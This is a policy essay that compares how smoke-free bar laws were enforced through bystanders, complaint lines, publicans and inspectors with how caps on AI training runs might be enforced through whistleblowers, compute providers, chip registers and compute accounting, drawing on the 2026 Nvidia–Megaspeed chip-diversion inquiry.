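The best test of what makes a law self-enforcing comes from comparing two kinds of tobacco law. Jacobson and Wasserman (1999), in *The Implementation and Enforcement of Tobacco Control Laws*, examined how seven US states and nineteen localities carried out their tobacco laws. Government agencies rarely enforced the laws on smoking indoors, but compliance was generally high. Jacobson and Wasserman attribute this to changed norms about where people should smoke. Laws against selling tobacco to minors were not self-enforcing, and officials often had to check shops periodically.

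Chaloupka, Cook and colleagues (2008) argue in *Enhancing Compliance with Tobacco Control Policies* that shops profit enough from illegal cigarette sales to make systematic policing necessary. For indoor smoking, pressure from non-smokers does much to help enforce the law. Public approval is unlikely to explain the difference, since few adults can have thought that shops should sell cigarettes to fourteen-year-olds.

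The two laws also differ in who is present when somebody breaks them. People breathing a coworker's smoke in an office are there and want it to stop. But when a shopkeeper sells cigarettes to a teenager, both want the sale, and the parents who would object are absent.

Cigarette taxes are a third case. Americans who bought untaxed cigarettes online generally owed the tax to their own state, but according to Chaloupka and colleagues, virtually nobody paid it without active enforcement. Evading the tax saved money, and no bystander could see it happen.

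| Rule | Does breaking it pay? | Is someone present who objects? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking in offices | No | Usually | High compliance, little enforcement |
| No smoking in bars | Often, for the owner | Sometimes | Mixed |
| No tobacco sales to minors | Yes, for the shop | Rarely | Repeated checks needed |
| Tax on cigarettes bought online | Yes, for the smoker | No | Almost no compliance without enforcement |

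Profit and the lack of an objecting witness occur together in this table, so it cannot show which matters more. But an illegal training run would have both, because the developer could gain a great deal from it and most of the people who knew about it would be working on it.

The political scientist Robert Kagan and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick had made the argument about witnesses in a 1993 chapter, "Banning Smoking: Compliance Without Enforcement". They wrote that a no-smoking rule gave non-smokers the standing to ask a smoker to stop, and that smokers mostly accepted the request as legitimate. The chapter and Jacobson and Wasserman's study both appeared before most bans in bars, so they mainly describe self-enforcement where it was easiest.

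The ban in Irish pubs needed more help from officials. Chaloupka and colleagues say that even clean-air laws need some enforcement, at least at first, and the Office of Tobacco Control reports that Ireland's health service put significant extra resources into introducing the ban. Ireland had about 7,000 bars, according to Howell's *Smoke-free bars in Ireland*, and in the first year inspectors made enough visits to licensed premises to average more than two per bar. The authorities had taken only 11 bars to court when Howell wrote in 2005. Ireland is therefore good evidence that a ban can work with few punishments, but weaker evidence that few inspections are enough.

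### The fragile norm

Irish customers had smoked in pubs for generations, and many people expected them to ignore the ban. In his blog post *Smoking bans and public norms* (2009), the political scientist Henry Farrell admits that he expected this too and tries to explain his mistake.

Farrell argues that laws which fit existing norms are easy to implement, while laws which oppose them fail unless people think punishment is likely. Laws against music file-sharing failed, for example, because users saw nothing wrong with it and knew they would probably not be caught. The pub smoking ban also seemed to oppose existing norms, but Farrell guesses that the old norm, under which smokers lit up and everyone else put up with it, was much more fragile than it appeared. Once the law changed, people who had put up with the smoke found it easier to challenge smokers and shame them into stopping, and a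 new, sturdier norm took hold.

He says himself that his only evidence was anecdote and personal observation, but surveys from New Zealand and Ireland support the first half of the argument. They suggest that a majority disliked the old norm while nearly every bar still followed it. In 2004, when people were smoking in 95% of the New Zealand bars surveyed, 81% of the public already agreed that bar workers had a right to a smoke-free workplace, as did 55% of bar managers. Howell cites an Irish poll from before the ban in which 67% of the public, and nearly 40% of smokers, supported the ban.

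The surveys provide less evidence about why smoking then fell. Customers may have shamed smokers into stopping, but bar owners also had new legal duties, and New Zealand had run a television campaign about the smoke that bar workers breathed. Any of these could have caused the fall.

Readers of Farrell's post soon raised the Netherlands, where a late ban had met civil disobedience and the government seemed ready to exempt bars without employees. One reader said the resistance came from small bars that regulars had treated for decades as a second living room. If that is right, the Dutch case limits Farrell's argument without refuting it. A law can overturn a fragile norm only where some of the people present dislike that norm, and in a bar full of old friends who all smoke, there may be nobody to challenge the smoking.

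Another reader described a smoker visiting Michigan, where smoking in bars was still legal, who went outside anyway because lighting up indoors felt like "pissing on the table". This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how people can follow a norm even where the law that helped create it doesn't apply.

### Complaint lines in Ireland and New Zealand

Some smokers ignore a polite request, so health authorities gave the public a number to call. Ireland's Office of Tobacco Control encouraged people to complain to the proprietor first and to phone only if the response was unsatisfactory. The phone line backed up social pressure, and inspectors used the calls to decide which premises to visit.

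Irish authorities recorded 2,826 complaints in the first year, including 2,088 about licensed premises and only 74 about restaurants. The phone line took 2,277 complaint calls, 841 queries and 473 prank calls.

New Zealanders complained far less. In the first weekend of the ban, the health ministry's phone line received only 12 reports of smoking in bars. Officials had received 94 complaints about licensed premises after four months and 196 after ten, in a country with more than 9,900 such premises. The police took no direct part in enforcing the law.

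Thomson and Wilson infer from these figures that fewer than 2% of licensed premises had problems with compliance. That is probably too optimistic. The April 2005 survey, effectively a snapshot, found people smoking in 2.6% of bars, and many more bars must have had a smoker at some point in ten months. The 2% figure also covers licensed restaurants, which probably complied better than bars, but most customers who see someone smoking evidently don't report it.

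People's willingness to complain also seems to differ between countries. Ireland had about 30 complaints per 100 bars in a year, while New Zealand had about two per 100 licensed premises in ten months. Irish pubs failed more checks, but the gap in complaints looks too wide for that to explain all of it. A regulator that relied on complaints would have had a very different picture of bars in Ireland than in New Zealand.

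Telephone complaint lines were a practical way to enforce smoking bans. Any customer could recognise a violation without training and report it for free. If one customer kept quiet, other customers could report violations the next evening.

### What insiders and suppliers could observe

The public cannot see a training run, so the witnesses would have to be employees, contractors and suppliers.

The engineers who set up a training run would know the most about it, but anyone who knew the number of parameters and training tokens could estimate the total FLOP and compare it with the legal threshold. This would make violations of a 10^24 FLOP cap easier for whistleblowers to report than violations of a ban on systems that match human cognitive performance, where an employee would have to argue about what the model could do.

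Other staff would have partial evidence. Someone in finance or data-centre operations might know how many chips were busy and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the FLOP a training run could have used. They might not know whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

Suppliers would know even less. A chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, and a utility can measure a data centre's power draw, which for 100,000 H100s is well over 100 megawatts, but neither can tell from this what the chips are computing. Their reports could help a regulator find an undeclared data centre, but would rarely prove that a declared one had been used to break a training-run limit.

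The number of people who understand what is going on matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows that a run is illegal has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98^n, where n is the number who know:

- 10 people: 18%
- 50 people: 64%
- 200 people: 98%

A developer planning to break the limit would therefore have good reason to tell each team only what it needed to know. The assumption that employees decide independently whether to report is also optimistic. Colleagues hear the same justifications from the same managers and often own shares in the same company, so if one stays silent, the others probably will too.

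A report of a training run would have to lead to action quickly, because a very large cluster can pass 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, and if the run finishes before anyone investigates, the developer has the model. Delay matters less with smoking. A customer's complaint usually comes too late to stop that cigarette, but the pub will be open the next day and an inspector can catch the next one.

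### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53 contains the main American protections written for AI staff. According to AGORA, which reproduces the act, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation.

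If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it a monthly update, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A three-week training run could finish before the first monthly update, but employees can go straight to the Attorney General.

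The protection for reporting dangers is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, identifies several gaps:

- Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which could mean much of the workforce or only a small safety team.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.
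- The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.
- Contractors have no protection, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Contractors lost their whistleblower protection late in the passage of California's AI safety bill, as an analysis by the California State Assembly confirms. Earlier drafts had covered them along with board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The article also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

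A training-run limit would by itself close the most serious of these gaps. AI staff have had trouble finding protection because whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and most of the dangers that worry staff don't involve breaking a law. If a statute capped training runs, exceeding the cap would be illegal, and California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. To be protected, an engineer who reported a run over the cap would not have to work on a safety team or show that anyone might die. The gap for contractors would remain.

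Congress has not yet passed a national equivalent. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, regard Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, as the strongest proposal. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding contractors. For a training-run limit, the amendment's coverage of contractors may matter more than its wider definition of danger.

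Federal law could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override it, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive because it is not an AI law, but SB 53's protection for reporting dangers might not.

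Nobody yet knows how often employees use SB 53. The Attorney General's first annual summary of their reports is due from January 2027.

### Whether researchers would enforce a limit on one another

A legal right to report is of little use if nobody wants to exercise it, but some AI staff clearly do. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues recount that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that June asking for the right to warn the public about AI.

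Politicians have paid attention to insiders since then. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for the Senate bill. A coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer as a reason for binding standards. No law has resulted yet. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and the coalition letter does not include whistleblower protection among its minimum demands.

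Farrell's argument offers some hope that a law would bring more people forward. Researchers who are privately uneasy about larger models may now assume that their colleagues are not, just as non-smokers in a pub might once have assumed that nobody else minded the smoke. Under a cap, an objector could point out that a training run exceeded the legal limit, instead of having to win an argument about risk as they do now.

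There are several reasons to doubt that this would be enough. A non-smoker who speaks up risks a rude reply and gets cleaner air within minutes, whereas a researcher who speaks up may lose a career and a fortune for a benefit that everybody shares. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, argues that the moral responsibility the law places on employees is far greater than the legal responsibility it places on companies. Staff who own shares also stand to gain if an illegal run succeeds, so their position is closer to that of a pub owner than to that of a customer bothered by the smoke.

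Objectors also tend to leave. A resignation may get Congress's attention, but it removes a potential witness from the company, and the people who remain are on average more comfortable with what the company is doing. After enough departures, an AI company could become like the Dutch living-room bar, with nobody inside who objects. Some staff might think it their duty to keep quiet, particularly if they believed that a less careful company or a rival country would otherwise develop the technology first.

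The norm against smoking also grew stronger once people experienced the benefits of a ban, which would not happen with a norm against large training runs. In New Zealand, smokers' support for smoke-free bars rose from 22% to 42% in the five months around the start of the ban, and bar managers' support rose from 44% to 60% in about six. They had seen what a smoke-free bar was like, and many evidently preferred it. If a training-run limit prevented a catastrophe, nobody would see that benefit, though researchers would notice every model they were not allowed to build.

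A norm among researchers could still make secret runs riskier, especially runs that need hundreds of informed staff, but it is a poor substitute for inspectors. Jacobson and Wasserman thought their findings were a bad sign for health measures that need state-level enforcement and face powerful, well-connected opponents. A limit on training runs closely fits that description. They advised campaigners to consider who would enforce a law and with what sanctions, and expected delays and compliance problems where the legislation did not specify this.

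## Making venue owners responsible, and the equivalent duty on compute providers and chip sellers

Smoke-free laws rely on bystanders and inspectors, but they also make the owner or manager of the premises a gatekeeper, a third party legally responsible for stopping other people's violations. A publican, for example, can break the law by letting customers smoke.

Governments use gatekeepers in many other fields. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks, which must keep records on their customers and act against illicit payments. An authority can find every bank in a country far more easily than every money launderer, and launderers eventually have to deal with a bank.

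People use the word "self-policing" for a pub that stops its customers from smoking. They also use it for a company that promises to limit its own training runs, which is very different because the company has to give up something it wants. Nearly all the evidence from smoke-free laws is about businesses policing their customers, so it supports duties on companies that rent out computing power much better than it supports trust in AI developers' own promises.

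### What the law asks of a publican

Under the guidelines that members of the tobacco treaty adopted in 2007, venue owners should put up no-smoking signs, remove ashtrays, monitor the premises and take reasonable steps when somebody smokes. Those steps can include asking the person to stop, refusing to serve them, asking them to leave and, if all that fails, calling the authorities.

Most of this is ordinary bar work, since publicans already refuse drinks to customers who are drunk or under age. But many protested that they were not the "smoke police". Their objection had some merit, because the state was asking them to do unpaid enforcement work, sometimes late at night with one member of staff on duty, and to annoy the customers they relied on for income.

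Lawmakers partly addressed the protest by requiring only reasonable efforts, as in California and Ireland. This limit makes the duty easier to meet, but it also gives managers a defense in court. In England, a manager who fails to stop a smoker can escape liability by showing that they neither knew nor should have known about the smoking.

Governments also have to tell owners what their duties are. *Signs, Fines and Compliance Officers* (Wynne, Guillaumier and colleagues, 2018) summarises the World Health Organization's advice, which includes sending businesses information packs on their responsibilities, appointing inspectors, and allowing a grace period in which officials warn violators before punishing anyone.

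### Why some owners enforced the ban and others did not

*Implementation of a workplace smoking ban in bars* (Montini and Bero, 2008) draws on interviews with bar employers in California, the local officials who enforced the law, and the campaigners who helped to introduce it. Owners found it easier to comply if doing so cost little, if competing bars were complying too, and if enforcement was authoritative, consistent and uniform. Minimal penalties, late enforcement and nearby bars that allowed smoking made it harder.

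The point about competition is convincing, even though interviews like these don't show how much each stated reason mattered and bar owners have an obvious motive for blaming their rivals. An owner who enforces the ban alone may lose smokers to another bar, but if every bar enforces it, the smokers have nowhere better to go. Inspections therefore also help owners who already comply, by stopping rivals from profiting by ignoring the law.

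Many of the officials wanted to give up their local discretion and hand enforcement in bars to a state agency. Montini and Bero conclude that a provincial or national government is best placed to implement a ban on smoking in bars because local politics is complex.

In practice, the bartender on duty, rather than the owner, often controls whether people smoke in a bar. *Compliance with California smoke-free bar policy* (Moore and Lee, 2003) reports a study in which pairs of observers visited 121 randomly selected stand-alone bars in San Francisco on four occasions, and researchers interviewed 60 staff and customers. Across 481 observations, customers were far more likely to be smoking where employees were smoking. If the test compared two yes-or-no answers, the reported chi-squared value of 107.5 implies a correlation of about √(107.5 / 481) ≈ 0.47, which is strong for behaviour of this kind.

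Moore and Lee explain the link partly by the bartender's authority. Customers want to please the person who serves them, and they follow that person's example. Customers could also influence the bartender, who may see no point in going outside to smoke when surrounded by smokers every night. Repeat visits to the same bars also make the result look more certain than it is. But the observations suggest that gatekeepers who want to break a rule are poor at enforcing it.

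Wynne and colleagues searched for studies published since 1980 on how to enforce smoke-free policies and found only 26 that met their criteria, six of them in hospitality venues. Nineteen concerned the people responsible for a space, such as managers, rather than individual smokers. Ten dealt with penalties or enforcement officers, and the reviewers rated all ten methodologically weak.

Some findings do concern gatekeepers. Venues complied better when managers did not smoke and fewer staff smoked, which fits the San Francisco result. Taxi drivers in one study said they enforced the ban on passengers mainly because it was the law and carried fines. In two American studies, officials mailed local businesses information about the law. Awareness rose in both, but compliance rose in only one.

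The studies use different standards for success. One reported 39% compliance in a hospital unit as a good result, while another described 40% in restaurants as low. Nobody has isolated the effect of making owners responsible, because governments introduced that duty together with the ban, the inspectors and the publicity.

### Compute providers as gatekeepers

For AI training, the closest equivalent to a publican is a compute provider, a company that owns data centres and rents computing power to others. Many developers rent because large clusters are expensive to build. Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries, partly because regulators now depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. Providers could give regulators a second source of evidence.

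They propose four roles for it:

- As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much compute.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of what they are doing, such as whether a training run has passed a reporting threshold.
- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

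The last three are close to what a publican does:

| Task | Publican | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Know the customer | Seldom necessary | Verify identity before renting out a large cluster |
| Notice violations | Look round the bar | Measure the compute that each customer uses |
| Stop violations | Ask the smoker to stop, refuse service | Suspend access to the chips |
| Involve officials | Phone an inspector | Report very large runs |

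A compute provider needs to check customers' identities, a practice banks call "know your customer", to tell whether a customer has a licence or is acting for someone else. A pub has little need for this check because smoking there is a violation whoever does it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, would have required American providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers above a compute threshold, then add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

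In some ways a compute provider is better placed than a publican. It meters usage for billing, so it already has much of the evidence, and it can end a violation remotely without confronting anyone. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from other work without reading a customer's code or data, although they acknowledge that customers might try to disguise the training.

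A compute provider has much more to lose than a pub owner does. A pub owner who refuses to serve one smoker loses the price of a few drinks. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP brings in about $110 million, and the customer may be one of only a handful that buy on that scale. A provider that reported such a customer could lose the account for good.

Montini and Bero's finding about competitors applies even more strongly here. Smokers could walk to another bar, but a developer can rent chips in another country without moving any staff. Heim and colleagues accept that many countries must adopt their scheme for it to work, since AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. They add that foreign governments and companies may distrust American providers that report on their customers.

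### The American rule on remote access

The United States recently imposed a similar gatekeeper duty, though for a different purpose. Export rules had long restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to prevent companies from circumventing the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

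The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, but the exporter must report those transactions.

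To comply, a chip seller has to know who its customers' customers are and who owns them. This is somewhat like requiring a brewery to check that the pubs it supplies are enforcing the smoking ban. Each extra company in the supply chain gives someone another chance to lie or to avoid asking questions.

The rule depends on who is renting the chips, not on the size of the model, so an American developer can still train a model of any size. But a training-run limit that relied on providers would need many of the same measures, including identity checks, ownership records and a licensing office able to process them.

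### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Members of Congress are scrutinizing how well Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, has controlled who gets them. Officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that was one of Nvidia's major customers, diverted chips to China. No charges against either company are public.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that its staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence to support the claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). But some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. When Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter learned of this, he halted shipments.

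Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, a month after Commerce Department investigators had asked for its sales records. Nvidia calls the block voluntary. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Gioino (2026) quotes Nvidia's statement that Megaspeed was not then on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters cannot freely supply. The department also had not sent an "is informed" letter, its formal notice that a company needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

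The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List only in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months earlier, which counts in favour of using sellers as gatekeepers, although Nvidia acted only after investigators had shown an interest.

Nvidia's decision to stop its own sales may not have been enough. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, that would buy roughly 25,000 H100s. Running at half speed, they would pass the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a day. Many Nvidia chips reach their users inside servers that other companies build and sell, so a block list has little effect unless those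 companies follow it too.

Huang's public account changed as the inquiry went on. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 he was still confident and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

Jensen Huang answered questions under oath from two House committees for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), records that he no longer denied that chip smuggling had occurred. Gregory Meeks, the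 committee's senior Democrat, went further and said Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

The same summary lists things that Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped selling to it. He said that Teter was responsible for export compliance. The head of a very large company may well not know such details, but Huang had told the public five weeks earlier that Nvidia had counted every chip.

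Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he used the past tense about Megaspeed, writing that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips. He acknowledged that recent media reports had raised further questions and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

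Several matters remain in dispute:

- **Whether Megaspeed diverted chips.** Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to it had turned up in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).
- **What Nvidia should have noticed.** Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace links between Megaspeed and past Chinese state investment. A thorough customer check might have found them, though past investment is not evidence of smuggling.
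- **What the government told Nvidia.** Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of its "is informed" letters. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not share its concerns with the company.
- **Whether Nvidia slowed the investigation.** The New York Times reported that a Commerce inquiry into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

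Lack of knowledge is central to Nvidia's defence. Huang testified that he believes the company never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. An English landlord could offer much the same defence about someone smoking in the toilets, but it would fail if the landlord should have known. American export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge, but prosecutors would have to prove the avoidance. A rule closer to Ireland's would make the seller show what reasonable efforts it had made, so failing to inspect a shipment would count against it.

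Huang also told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This is probably true, though a chip seller has an interest in believing it. Analysts' estimates of the number of smuggled chips run as high as 1.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Nvidia has created new compliance posts and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), such location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of several nearby data centres it is in.

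Knowing where a chip is would not reveal who was using it or for what. A chip seller loses most of its control on delivery, whereas a publican is on the premises every evening and a compute provider can cut off a customer at any time. Smoke-free laws put no duty on the shop that sold the cigarettes. Under a training-run limit, chip sellers could help a regulator by recording who bought large numbers of chips, but compute providers would be much better placed to stop a forbidden run.

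### When the developer owns the data centre

Gatekeeping works best when the gatekeeper and the regulated party want different things, but in AI they are often the same company. Heim and colleagues observe that many leading developers either run their own data centres or have close partnerships with companies that do. Google, for example, rents out computing power and also trains its own models, while Meta uses most of its computing power itself.

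Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover these companies too, so that a developer cannot escape them by classing its training as internal use or by failing to list itself as a customer. The duties would also produce records for an inspector to examine, and a manager who signed a false one could be held to account. But Google's cloud staff would be reporting on Google's own AI researchers, and both groups answer to the same chief executive. A smoking ban has a similar problem when the bartender who is supposed to enforce it smokes behind the bar.

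A partnership between separate companies is only a partial improvement, because a provider that has invested in a developer gains from the success of the developer's next model as well as from the rent. Independence matters more for an AI gatekeeper than for a publican, because a customer or an inspector can walk into a pub and see whether the publican is enforcing the ban.

Without an independent gatekeeper or an inspector, the only check is the developer's own restraint. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) argues in *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) that "waiting for industries to regulate themselves rarely works", and credits the fall in smoking to government action. But ASH is a campaign group, and cigarette makers are an extreme case because they profited directly from the harm. Some AI developers at least say that their product is dangerous and ask for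 regulation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had itself delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

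Outsiders have to take nearly all of this on trust. They do not know when the run would otherwise have begun, so they cannot tell whether the delay is really six weeks, and they cannot see whether the run has already started. Anthropic itself decides where smaller-scale research ends and pretraining the next model begins, and no training-run limit requires it to wait until January. Some tribal casinos in California also went smoke-free voluntarily, but anyone can check on them by walking in.

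None of this is a reason to think the announcement untrue. A company that delays loses ground when competitors are moving fast, and many employees would know if it had broken its word. But outsiders could have better evidence. Heim and colleagues name Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses as partners of Anthropic, and a provider can usually tell from its own usage records whether a customer has started a very large job. A law could require providers to confirm that a promised pause was taking place. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, though, and Google also competes with it, so a regulator would also need a way to check their reports.

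## What an inspection can establish in a bar and in a data centre

An environmental health officer who visits a pub to check the kitchen can usually tell within minutes whether somebody is smoking. Smoke is visible, its smell lingers after the cigarette is out, and the officer needs no instruments, documents or help from the landlord. An inspector who walked through a data centre would see servers and hear fans, but learn almost nothing about whether a developer was breaking a limit on training runs.

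### A visit to a pub

In Ireland, officers from the health boards and the Office of Tobacco Control covered the food, hospitality and health sectors, according to the records of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The Health and Safety Authority covered the workplaces it already visited, and treated smoking as part of their general compliance with safety law.

The first year's 42,706 inspections come to about 170 per working day. If each officer could manage four a day, the work would have occupied 40 to 50 people full time, and many of the visits would have taken place anyway. In 2008 officers made 25,350 inspections, two-fifths fewer than in the first year, and the authorities brought 24 cases, according to The Irish Times' *Record compliance with smoking ban* (2009).

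A visit establishes only what is happening at that moment, or shortly before it, but an officer can easily come back another evening.

### What an inspector of training runs would have to show

A smoker commits the whole offence in one room in a few minutes. A developer breaks a cap only when a running total passes the limit, after days or weeks of computation that looks much the same on the last day as on the first. To conclude that nobody has carried out a forbidden run, an inspector would have to establish that:

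- the authorities know about every large cluster;
- the declared chips are where the register puts them;
- nobody is using those chips for a forbidden run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way. They also want to check that developers describe their declared models accurately. This check matters for rules about a model's abilities but less for a simple cap on FLOP. Their methods target activities that use thousands of chips for several months and so would not affect most universities and small companies.

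The three findings depend on one another. Perfect monitoring of every known data centre would be of little use if a developer had an unknown one.

### Finding the clusters

Chip factories are the most promising place to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control computing hardware, reports that fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips as of 2023. An authority could give each AI chip an identity number at the factory and record every sale, move and disposal, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium.

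*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The chips all come through a narrow supply chain, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

Chips sold before the register opened would be harder to trace, and even a small gap in the register could be serious. If it covered 99% of a million H100s, the missing 10,000, running at half speed, could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law in about eight months. If Irish officials had overlooked 1% of the country's bars, they would have missed about 70, with no noticeable effect on air quality nationwide.

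Satellites and electricity records can help check the register from outside. Satellite images can show large buildings with heavy cooling equipment, infrared images the heat they give off, and grid data the power they use. Ansari notes that analysts could convert power use into a rough estimate of FLOP, but that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ten thousand H100s draw somewhat over 10 megawatts, and an ordinary factory can draw as much.

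Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. The great advantage of the images is that a state can use them to look for undeclared sites in another country without asking permission, which at least makes a false declaration riskier.

### Counting the chips

Once the authorities know about a data centre, inspectors can count what is in it. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, describes inspectors who would count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START treaty on nuclear weapons. The cameras matter because a count may be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave.

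To count the chips, the inspectors would also need the right to open everything, including boxes like those that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years.

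The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and that current chips lack the protection to stop a well-resourced state from extracting it.

### Accounting for the chips' work

The most direct check on how chips are used is compute accounting. The operator logs what each chip did and for how long. The verifier confirms as much of the log as possible, then works out whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would have been enough for a forbidden run.

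Ruling out a secret training run can require very complete records. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for more than 92% of that work. Over a year, the share rises to more than 99% because the total grows while the threshold stays the same. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, accounting for a little over a third of the year's work would be enough.

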